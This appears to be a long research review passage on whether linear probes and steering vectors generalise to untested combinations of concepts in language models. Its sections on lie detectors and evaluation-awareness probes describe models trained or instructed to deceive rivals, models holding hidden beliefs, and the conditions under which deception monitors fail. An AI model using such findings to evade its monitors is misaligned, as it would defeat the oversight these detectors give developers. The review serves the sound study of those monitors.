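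"And" is an easier test for a probe than "not". If a statement joins two claims, a score that adds up the truth of both is highest when both are true, so it ranks joint statements correctly, though the threshold may need to change. Negation is harder because truth is the product of association (whether the claim holds without the "not") and polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), each coded as +1 or −1. Suppose a score adds a times the association to b times the polarity. True statements then score a + b and −a − b, and false ones score a − b and b − a. Both pairs average zero whatever a and b are, so no such score can separate true from false, and the model has to compute the product itself before a linear probe can detect it. Joint statements are still harder to separate than simple ones, and Marks and Tegmark saw clear structure for them only in later layers.

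### Allies, rivals and a secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a paper on deception, contains a controlled version of the negation problem. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. If the bit B is coded as −1 or +1, and the role R as +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, the model should answer BR. When all the training examples involve allies, R is constant and B = BR, so nobody can tell a probe for the truth from a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The multiplication rules of factorial designs give the same identity, though the paper does not use them.

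The table compares probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on both roles. The figures are AUROCs for the secret bit on rival questions, at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Allies only | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded likewise | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
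| Llama 3.1 8B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The model had not hidden or erased the truth where the probe scored 0.006, since the last column shows that another linear probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations. An alias means that two readings fit the training data, but it doesn't determine which one the probe will follow. In the bottom two rows, the probe mostly followed the truth. The two Llama rows come from the same base model and the same task, with different training settings, so a tester who knows the base model still can't predict which reading the probe will follow.

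Two probes can also score the same on the tested set but differently outside it. Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama model 14 system prompts. A probe fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival questions across all 14 prompts, while probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000. On one prompt, both the frozen and the refitted probe scored perfectly on new ally questions, but on the same rival questions the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

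The probes trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, and no experiment equalised the numbers. The prompt also states the secret bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. For the reward-trained Gemma model, directions trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Varying the role had removed one alias, but the training prompts still all supplied the bit in the same way.

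### Crossed tests of lie detectors and test detectors

Lie detectors trained on more natural data have the same trouble with several concepts at once. The persona results of von Klinski and colleagues did not show which concept had caused the probes' errors, so the researchers built three more datasets. Each sets truth against one possible cause: how likely the answer is, whether the persona believes it, or whether it follows the instruction. In the compliance test, for example, the model is told to put its answer in square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

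In most training data for lie detectors, true answers are also compliant. Results on such data reflect the sum of the coefficients for truth and compliance, while results on the new test reflect their difference. The table gives AUROCs for probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each identified by its training data.

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts, stated in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
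| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The facts of the first row, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes in the comparison scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the ninth gave inverted results on other tests. The first row is the most informative because that probe's training data already included both affirmative and negated statements. This separated the target concept from negation but not from compliance.

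The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. As they note, its perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate truth from these concepts. Its AUROC of 0.976 on true and false answers under the same persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no anti-factual personas. Its AUROC on the persona data was at least 0.900 in each of three models.

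A probe can pass all three tests and still fail on the persona data. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounding concepts, but the three concepts already tested may also interact. Likelihood, belief and compliance all oppose truth in the persona data, whereas each test targets only one of them, so a probe could handle each alone and fail when they coincide. A test that sets two of them against truth at a time would help to separate these explanations.

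Detectors have even more trouble when the lie comes about in a different way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney 2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, performance dropped sharply for every detector that used activations or output probabilities. A judge that read the model's written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. A tested set that contains only prompted lies does not cover trained ones, even if the concepts are additive, because the value "trained" does not appear in the set.

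Probes have transferred better to new languages in the few tests so far. A probe that *Rift* trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. Changing the template that elicited the lie lowered the average AUC to 0.873 within a family of models. The language result concerns the contrast between lies and honest answers, so it is little evidence of whether one threshold would work in all five languages. AUC can also stay perfect when an interaction shrinks the gap between the two without closing it. As with *Rift*'s transfer between subjects, the probe may just be detecting the template.

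Probe performance also depends on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained a probe for each of 16 types and found that only 8 ranked among the three best probes for their own type. Several types, such as hoaxes and forgeries, were easy for many of the probes. According to Jayabahu's account of the same work, the choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among about 2,000 probes, all scored on fixed data.

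Devbunova's second probe for evaluation awareness learned from all four combinations of purpose and layout. It classified every free-form "test" prompt correctly, while the first probe had caught none. These were new prompts, but they came from combinations the second probe had trained on, so the experiment does not show how well it works on an unseen combination. Each combination's prompts also came from a different source, so a probe could learn to recognise the sources without representing purpose.

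One of Devbunova's additional checks gives some reason for doubt. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. These prompts exist to test models, but they are harmful requests, whereas the tests in the training data were exam questions and dialogues. Crossing layout with purpose removed one alias but did not vary the subject of the tests.

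### When the concepts outnumber the dimensions

Linear probes did better when their training data was more varied in the experiments by Marks and Tegmark, Jayabahu, Devbunova, and von Klinski and colleagues. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe a case where varied data would not be enough. They write the activation as y = Wz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of W is one concept's direction. Under superposition, z has more entries than y. Every concept is still linearly represented, in the sense that it adds its own vector to y, but a linear probe may be unable to read it from y.

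The paper's smallest example has three concepts in a two-dimensional activation space, with at most two concepts active at once. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but the pair 1 and 3 is withheld. The task is to predict whether z₁ is above 0.5.

To see what goes wrong, place the three directions in a plane at 120° to one another, so that they add up to zero. This layout is a convenient choice for the calculation. A linear probe's score is a sum of z₁, z₂ and z₃ with some coefficients, and because the directions add up to zero, so must the coefficients. The ideal probe, with coefficients 1, 0 and 0, cannot exist. But a probe with coefficients 1, 0 and −1 can, and its score is

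z₁ − z₃

With a threshold of 0.5, this probe classifies all the training data correctly. When concepts 1 and 2 are active, z₃ is zero and the score is z₁. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, the score is never positive, and the right answer is always "no". On the withheld pair, z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6 give a score of 0.2, so the probe wrongly answers "no". If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases where z₁ exceeds 0.5, and its accuracy falls to 62.5%.

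More training data cannot produce a linear probe that is right everywhere. For concept 1, the correct answer is "yes" at both (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.6). The point halfway between their activations is also the activation for (0.3, 0, 0), where the correct answer is "no". A linear probe that answers "yes" at two points also answers "yes" at their midpoint, so it must get at least one of these three wrong. The correct boundary, z₁ = 0.5, is straight in terms of the concepts but bends when three concept dimensions are compressed into two activation dimensions. By the same argument, a probe for concept 2 fails even on the training pairs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed this pattern in their simulation, where linear probes for concepts 1 and 3 failed on the withheld pair and the probe for concept 2 was poor from the start.

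A nonlinear method can still recover all three values. Every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions, and only one mixture of those two produces it. Knowing that at most two concepts are active makes the answer unique.

The failing probe's score, z₁ − z₃, is a plain sum with no interactions. Because the score is additive and the training data determines all three coefficients, a tester could predict the score of 0.2 without seeing the withheld pair. Coverage is as good as it can be here, and it lets the tester predict that the probe will be wrong on that pair.

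### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

Real models have far more than two dimensions, but also far more concepts. If there are d concepts and at most k are active on any one text, nonlinear methods can in theory recover them from on the order of k·log(d/k) dimensions. Recovering them all with linear probes takes on the order of (k²/log k)·log(d/k), which grows roughly with the square of k. For 100 active concepts out of a million, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

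Those figures come from setting the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840 and still leave room to spare. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model stores or how many are active at once, so the example shows only what could happen in a model of ordinary size. The linear figure is for reading all the concepts, so a single concept whose direction overlaps little with the others can still have an excellent linear probe.

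They then ran larger simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, withholding certain combinations from training. The methods differ in what information they use about W, called the dictionary in this literature, and in how they search for z.

| Method | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with the true dictionary | about 0.97 at every size |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary, up to 500 concepts | 0.92 |
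| Linear probe on the activations, up to 500 concepts | 0.83 |

For each activation, sparse coding searches for the smallest set of concepts that explains it. With the true dictionary, it performed almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so the problem is solvable. But nobody has the true dictionary of a language model, and learning one became difficult as the number of concepts grew. Beyond about 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary did worse than the linear probe.

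Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent improvement over the linear probe at any size, and more data did not help them much. With 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, sparse coding learned a nearly correct dictionary from about 1,000 training examples, but the autoencoders still fell short at every amount of data tested.

### Encoder or dictionary

A sparse autoencoder could fail on new combinations because of its encoder or its decoder. The encoder computes the list of features in a single pass, using patterns learned from the combinations in the training data. The decoder, also called the dictionary, may contain the wrong directions. The two published accounts of these experiments attribute the failure to different parts.

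In the conference proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that the encoder is the dominant source of error, and that replacing it with a fresh search for each activation helps considerably "even when using a dictionary learned by an SAE". But in a later version of the paper, they report that this replacement brought no meaningful improvement with the same dictionary, and that many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. A correction note in that version mentions only changes to one table, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

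The later account seems safer to rely on because it describes the swap of encoders and measures the learned directions against the true ones. It finds that autoencoders are bad at both encoding and learning the dictionary. If the encoder were the only problem, someone with a trained autoencoder could keep its features and replace the encoder with a slower search, but if the dictionary is wrong, the features need to be learned again.

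The differences are small on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These results show that sparse coding's slower search is feasible on a real model. They don't show how any of the methods handles a new combination, because the training and test sets contained the same kinds of text.

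This evidence is missing partly because suitable data is scarce. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. Their claim is consistent with the probe and autoencoder benchmarks described so far, including the recent MAxBench. It is slightly too broad for language research as a whole, because Mahajan and colleagues had already withheld combinations of label and negation words from MultiNLI, although they retrained the whole model. Those six groups could be reused to test probes on fixed activations. The persona data and Devbunova's four cells would also work, but each crosses only a few concepts.

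### Telling the two failures apart

If a probe fails on a combination that was missing from its training data, the first thing to try is to add labelled texts from that combination, weight every combination equally, and fit a new linear probe to the same activations. If the new probe ranks unseen texts correctly in every combination, the information was linearly readable and the original probe failed because of its training data. Testing the original probe on more combinations would have revealed the fault.

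The failures with negation in OLMo 2 and Apertus, with rivals in Jayabahu's game, and with compliance in von Klinski and colleagues' tests all belong to this group, because other linear probes succeeded on the same models. Even random features allow accurate probes, so success after refitting shows that a linear probe can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model uses the label.

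If the refitted linear probe still fails, a nonlinear probe can be trained on the same texts. If it succeeds, the concept is present in a form that no linear probe at that layer can read, as in the three-concept example. If it also fails, the model may not have computed the concept by that layer. In Jayabahu's version with inferred bits, a linear probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B but reached 1.000 at a later layer, so changing layers was enough. The published tests on language models show no clear case of superposition alone making a linear probe fail on a new combination, but hardly any of them compared linear and nonlinear probes in a way that could have found one.

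All of this requires labelled texts from the combination that failed. Such texts are easy to write for negated statements, but Jayabahu notes that a monitor's developers may have none for a model that deceives its users and has not yet been caught. They can deliberately train models to deceive, as Cooney did, but then they have to assume that a model that learned deception by itself would produce similar activations.

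## How steering vectors fare when contexts and vectors are combined

A steering vector enters an untested combination when someone applies it in a context where nobody has tried it, such as a new question format, or adds a second vector at the same time. As before, we can treat a vector V as a concept that is either off or on, so its effect is the contrast between the two. Under the additive model, this contrast is the same in every context C and alongside every other vector W. The double difference of V and C measures the additive model's error in a new context, and the double difference of V and W measures its error with a second vector. Either error can be small when the other is large.

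### A vector tied to the letter of the answer

Researchers often build and test steering vectors on multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to score. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a vector changes. Each entry in NormBank, the paper's main dataset, describes a behaviour in a setting and labels it taboo, normal or expected. In the questions used to produce the vectors, A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. A vector from "taboo" to "expected" could therefore push the model towards the meaning "expected", the letter C or the bottom row of the list. These three always occurred together, so the design has resolution II.

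The researchers then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. If A now means "expected", a vector for the meaning should steer the model towards A, while a vector for the letter should still steer it towards C. The table shows how far steering moved the model's preference from the starting option to the target option, measured as a difference in log-likelihood. The figures are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

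| Meanings of A, B, C | Change, scored by letter | Change, scored by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

When every label had a new letter, steering towards a meaning moved the model slightly away from it.

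We can divide the original 4.63 between meaning and letter. Suppose the vector adds a to the preference because of the meaning and b because of the letter, raising the target by as much as it lowers the starting option and leaving the third option unchanged. In the first row, a + b = 4.63. In each of the last three rows, two labels trade letters and one keeps its own. A vector can connect three pairs of labels. When the change is scored by meaning, the letter contributes −b for the pair that trades letters and b/2 for each of the other two pairs, so these contributions cancel on average. The averages of the last three rows therefore estimate a and b directly, as 0.92 and 3.63, which add up to 4.55, close to 4.63.

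The second and third rows, where every label moves, provide a check on the formula. It predicts b − a/2 = 3.17 by letter and a − b/2 = −0.89 by meaning, and the measured averages are 3.04 and −0.65. The effects of meaning and letter are therefore roughly additive, and about four fifths of the original gain came from the letter. This share is an average over pairs of labels, and individual swaps vary a good deal.

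Reassigning the letters left each letter in its row, so Gao and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate letter from row. They crossed the six assignments with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions. The effect depended on the identifier's place in its own sequence. A vector built to favour C also favoured Z and 3, wherever they appeared in the list. Testing the vector with new symbols in the old order would have missed the problem.

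Most of the letter effect appeared when the researchers steered in later layers. The part of the vector along directions that shift the model's preference between option identifiers had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect. By the algebra used earlier for truth and negation, building the vector from equal numbers of all six assignments should cancel the letter's contribution.

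The result did not hold for every model and dataset. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the letter mattered more overall but not in the Qwen model. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the meaning mattered more. However, the researchers steered in middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and about three quarters of the way through the network for the other two datasets. Since the letter effect appears mainly in late layers, the difference in results could come from the datasets or the layers.

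### New wording for the same task

Rewording a question seems to do much less harm. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf used 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Each template's vector was tested on the other seven templates' prompts as well, for a total of 4,032 directed pairs.

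The table shows part of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Accuracy, same template | Accuracy, other templates |
|---|---|---|
| opposites | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Spanish had the largest drop, mostly because a few templates produced weak vectors. In all six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy on the others (0.80 to 0.93). Moving a vector from a natural sentence to a symbolic template reduced accuracy no more than moving it between two natural sentences. For these tasks, the average interaction between vector and template is therefore small.

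The reported accuracies overstate how well a user should expect the vectors to transfer. They come from the best layer and strength found in a search, whereas someone applying a vector to a new template has to choose both beforehand. They also include some answers the model would get right without steering, because every template contains a hint such as the word "antonym". Averaged over tasks, the vectors raised accuracy by 0.25 to 0.41, depending on the model.

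Nadaf changed the question but kept the right answer to a given word the same, while Gao and colleagues kept the question and changed the symbol for the right answer. "Works in new contexts" is therefore too broad a claim for either study. A tester should list the wording of the question and the form of the answer as separate concepts.

### Predicting where a vector will be unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some examples. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). They also found that steering worked well on some datasets and hardly at all on others, and that changes to the prompt could weaken it.

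Braun investigated why steering is sometimes unreliable, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions. Each training pair contains one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference in activations between them. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

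The first result can be read in terms of interactions. Each example's difference is v + rᵢ, where v is the average difference and rᵢ is the remainder specific to example i. The average is the main effect of the behaviour, and the remainders combine random variation with the behaviour's interactions with the content of the examples. If the differences all have the same length and their average cosine similarity with v is 0.5, then v accounts for 0.5² = 25% of their squared length. The other 75% varies from one example to the next, and adding v to the activations does not supply it. A researcher can calculate this percentage from the training data before doing any steering.

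Agreement between examples is different from agreement between whole vectors. Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Nadaf likewise found that, for a given task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether one would work on the other's prompts. Taking similarity into account explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the task alone.

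*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers another predictor, based on the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token it makes most likely. For 24 two-valued concepts in five models, the logit lens's best accuracy across layers closely tracked the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering by continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while steering by whether a number is odd or even typically raised it by less than 0.01.

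Nadaf's results seem to contradict this. On country capitals, steering the Llama base model reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time, even at its best layer. Such cases made up 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. The results probably differ because the two studies built different kinds of vector. Billa subtracted prompts with other answers from prompts with one particular answer, so the vector pushes towards a fixed token and has to line up with the output. Nadaf's vectors steer the model towards doing a task and work best in early layers, which leaves many layers to compute the answer. If so, evidence that the logit lens predicts steering for one kind of vector doesn't apply to the other.

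### Two features at once

Mueller and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether interventions are additive, using sentences from the grammar with 48 combinations of voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They first studied how well probes and sparse autoencoders identify a concept that is correlated with another in the training data. They oversampled positive sentences about science to produce correlations from 0 to 1, then tested on sentences without the correlation.

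Probes and SpADE, a type of autoencoder, identified concepts about as well at a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts as at lower correlations, but got worse above that. Two balanced binary concepts disagree in a quarter of the texts at a correlation of 0.5, but in only 5% at 0.9. Probes still beat all the autoencoders up to a correlation of about 0.9.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between pairs of texts, did as well when the correlation between two concepts was 1 as when it was 0. At 1 the concepts are fully aliased, so an SSAE must also assume that only a few concepts change between two texts. With other autoencoders, aliasing affected the generated text, where features learned from fully correlated data tended to change several concepts at once.

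Next, Mueller and colleagues steered with the single feature that best matched each concept. They set it to between 0.1 and 5 times its highest value in the training data, and used linear probes on the final layer to measure the change in log-odds for every concept. Their selectivity score divides the intended change by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the correlation. Because that sum covers seven to nine values, a score of 0.25 means the typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means it is about 15% as large.

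These side effects would have been hard to foresee from the texts on which the features were active, because most features responded to only one concept by the usual correlational measures. A feature can thus respond only to sentiment by these measures and still change the subject area when amplified.

But when the researchers steered two features together, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. An earlier version of the paper instead chose features by their estimated influence on the probe. With those features, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 and R² from 0.93 to 1.00, so the pattern does not depend on which of the two selection methods is used.

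### Side effects without interactions

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Feature P is meant to make text more positive, and feature S to make it more scientific. The entries are changes in log-odds.

| Features switched on | Positive sentiment | Science |
|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | +1 |
| S | −0.5 | +4 |
| P and S, if they add up | +2.5 | +5 |

P has a side effect of +1 on science whether or not S is on. In factorial-experiment terms, each feature has main effects on several outputs, and the two features do not interact.

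If effects add, a tester with ten features can measure the unsteered model and each feature alone, then predict all 1,024 on-off combinations from those 11 runs. If the effects are also proportional to steering strength, the tester can cancel a side effect. For example, adding P at full strength and S at −0.25 leaves science unchanged, because 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, and raises positive sentiment by 3.125. Proportionality is a separate assumption, because two features' effects can add at every strength without either being linear. Mueller and colleagues tested only pairs, so predictions for three or more features also assume that no new interactions appear when more than two are combined.

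### Combining vectors in generated text

Results look much worse when a judge reads the text a steered model writes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 style traits, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme. They used the method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* on two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After tuning the layer and strength for each vector, they applied vectors in pairs, and a language model scored each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. When a vector was applied alone, its trait scored about 76 on average in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

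| Method of combining two vectors | Fall in trait score (Qwen, Llama) | Coherence (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| each at its own layer | 26.6, 18.9 | 40.5, 47.7 |
| second made orthogonal to the first | 28.5, 15.7 | 36.8, 56.0 |
| average of the tuned vectors | 29.9, 19.9 | 47.9, 65.0 |
| average after equalising lengths, layer 16 | 40.1, 25.7 | 97.0, 94.5 |
| average after equalising lengths, layer 20 | 20.1, 22.7 | 75.9, 87.6 |

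For single vectors, the researchers had accepted only settings with a coherence of at least 75. With pairs of vectors, only the last two methods reached that level. With four vectors, in tests on writing emails and summaries, the output of most methods showed no sign of the requested traits or showed the opposite traits.

Part of this loss comes from dilution, because averaging two vectors halves each of them. The last two methods fixed the total strength at twice the length of a typical vector, so each vector received a multiplier of about 1 when two were combined and about 0.5 when four were. The search for single vectors had started with multipliers from 1 to 5. Dilution also explains why coherence rose under these methods as Subbiah and colleagues added traits.

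The first method keeps each vector at its tuned strength, so none is diluted. Trait scores still fell by 19 to 27 points, and the text became largely incoherent. This result is the study's best evidence of a real conflict between vectors.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found similar losses in three models. They cite van der Weij and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that simply adding vectors was "largely unsuccessful" for several behaviours. Ghasemi and colleagues tested every single attribute, pair and triple from a set of five conversational tones, and did the same with five character traits, including deception, humour and empathy. A language model rated each requested attribute from 0 to 10. The table shows how much simply adding the vectors raised the average rating above the unsteered model's.

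| Model and attributes | One vector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tones | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, traits | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The measurement may have changed between columns. Each attribute occurs equally often among the singles, pairs and triples, so the unsteered model's average rating should be about the same in all three. But for tones in the smallest model it rose from 3.80 to 5.22. Perhaps the judge gives higher ratings when it has several attributes to consider, which would leave less room for steering to improve the rating and could account for some of the decline.

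### Vectors that cancel or reinforce each other

Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the failures of plain addition to the vectors' geometry. In one layer of the smallest model, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". The vectors' lengths also differed, by a factor of up to 2.8 in an early layer.

A dot product shows what this does to the activations. Adding v₁ and v₂ moves them along v₁'s own direction by

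|v₁| + |v₂| × cosine

When steering vectors v₁ and v₂ have equal lengths and are added together, the shift along v₁ is 55% of what v₁ produces alone if their cosine is −0.45, and 146% if it is 0.46. If v₂ were 2.8 times as long as v₁ and the cosine were −0.45, the shift would be 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 times what v₁ produces alone, so the activations would move opposite to the intended direction along v₁.

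Vectors can cancel without interacting. The 45% reduction is v₂'s effect along v₁'s direction when v₂ is applied alone, so it is a side effect in the same sense as P's effect on science. A linear probe that reads the activations along v₁ would show perfectly additive changes even while one vector counteracted the other. The researchers' remark that vectors cancel is therefore compatible with an R² near 1.

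The proposed method, ORBIT, replaces addition with a rotation. Within the space spanned by the vectors for all the requested attributes, it rotates the activation's component towards a combined target without changing that component's length. It acts only on tokens whose activations point away from at least one requested attribute. With two character traits in the smallest model, ORBIT raised the average rating by 2.27, compared with 0.74 for addition. With three tones, it did slightly worse than addition in two of the three models.

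ORBIT's success with traits suggests that much of the loss comes from how researchers combine vectors, rather than from limits on what the models can express. But ORBIT's rotation makes untested combinations harder to predict. Its target depends on the token and the other attributes, so the effect of two attributes together is no longer the sum of their separate effects, even in the layer where the rotation is applied.

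### Why the log-odds add up and the judged traits do not

The choice of scale could explain much of the difference between these studies. For example, suppose that a judge's score out of 100 is the probability that the trait is present, and that two vectors add perfectly in log-odds.

| Vectors | Log-odds of trait 1 | Score for trait 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 2 |
| vector 1 | +1 | 73 |
| vector 2 | −5.5 | 0.4 |
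| both | −0.5 | 38 |

Vector 2 lowers the log-odds of trait 1 by 1.5 whether or not vector 1 is on. On the judge's scale, it seems to do almost nothing alone, since the trait is already absent, but to remove half of vector 1's effect when both are on. The judged score falls by 35 points, more than most of the drops Subbiah and colleagues measured, even though the vectors don't interact in log-odds. Their published comparison can't rule this out because it compares the pair only with vector 1 alone, and omits trait 1's score under vector 2 alone and in the unsteered model.

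Scale cannot explain the incoherent text, however, and steering strength matters here. A vector strong enough to show its trait is often close to the point where the text breaks down, so two at full strength go past it. Ghasemi and colleagues avoided this by searching for the largest strength at which each combination stayed coherent, so the number of vectors in their tests may be confounded with the strength of each one, as it is in the averaging methods. If a model stays coherent only up to a fixed total steering strength, adding vectors will weaken every trait whether or not the traits conflict.

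Normalisation inside the model has a similar effect. Each layer rescales the activations to a standard size before processing them, so adding a second vector shrinks the first one's contribution. If the activation has length 1 and the steering vectors have length s, all at right angles, then after rescaling to length 1 a vector on its own contributes s/√(1 + s²), while each vector in a pair contributes s/√(1 + 2s²). The second vector therefore reduces the first one's contribution by 9% for s = 0.5, 18% for s = 1 and 27% for s = 3. With four vectors of length 1, each loses 37%. This is a true interaction between the vectors, and it grows with both their strength and their number.

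A probe on the final layer can miss much of the interaction between steering vectors. Each layer adds its output to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so the steering vectors remain in the final activations. A linear probe that reads these activations before the last rescaling picks up the vectors' exact sum, plus whatever the intermediate layers computed from them. The SSAE is the extreme case, because Mueller and colleagues trained it on the final layer, where they also placed their probes. If they steered it there too, its R² of 1.00 follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about the model. The other autoencoders were applied at the middle layer, so their results show that the later layers added little interaction.

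An R² close to 1 is also compatible with occasional large errors. When strengths range from 0.1 to 5, the main effects vary so much that they can keep R² high even if a few pairs of features interact.

The studies also differ in their models and concepts. Mueller and colleagues steered models with 70 million and about 2 billion parameters on sentences from a simple grammar, whereas the other two studies used instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and traits expressed throughout a reply. Model size alone seems unlikely to explain the different results, since the gains from plain addition shrank in both the 3-billion and the 8-billion Llama model. But none of the three studies reports both probe log-odds and judged scores for the same steered models, so the effects of measurement scale, steering strength and model can't be separated.

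People who use steering may change the context and the number of vectors at the same time. Subbiah and colleagues built vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then applied up to four at once to emails and summaries. Even single vectors often behaved differently on these tasks. Vectors for second-person narration and for headers lost much of their effect in both models, while the vector for tweet style became more effective. The two settings used different judges, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

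Benchmarks rarely test such concepts in combination. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing evaluations as fragmented. AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following, while CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages. A user who wants two vectors to work together in Spanish can look up results for each vector and perhaps for the language, but will seldom find the pair tested in Spanish. Predicting the pair's effect from those separate results assumes that the vectors don't interact with each other or with the language.

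## Choosing which combinations to test next

A tester can rarely fill every gap in a tested set. Which gaps to fill first depends on the claim, because each new combination separates some aliased effects and leaves others mixed. Statisticians have standard methods for choosing which combinations to add to an experiment, but applying them to probes is new. The probe scores below are again invented.

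### Adding one combination

The truth probe's six tested rows include neither true nor false negated Spanish statements. If only pairwise interactions exist, those rows determine the difference between the two missing scores (true minus false is −4) but not the scores themselves. If the tester then measures a score of −2 for true negated Spanish statements, false ones must score −2 + 4 = +2, still assuming only pairwise interactions. Testing one new combination therefore moves the score for false statements from "covered if additive" to "covered if only pairwise interactions exist".

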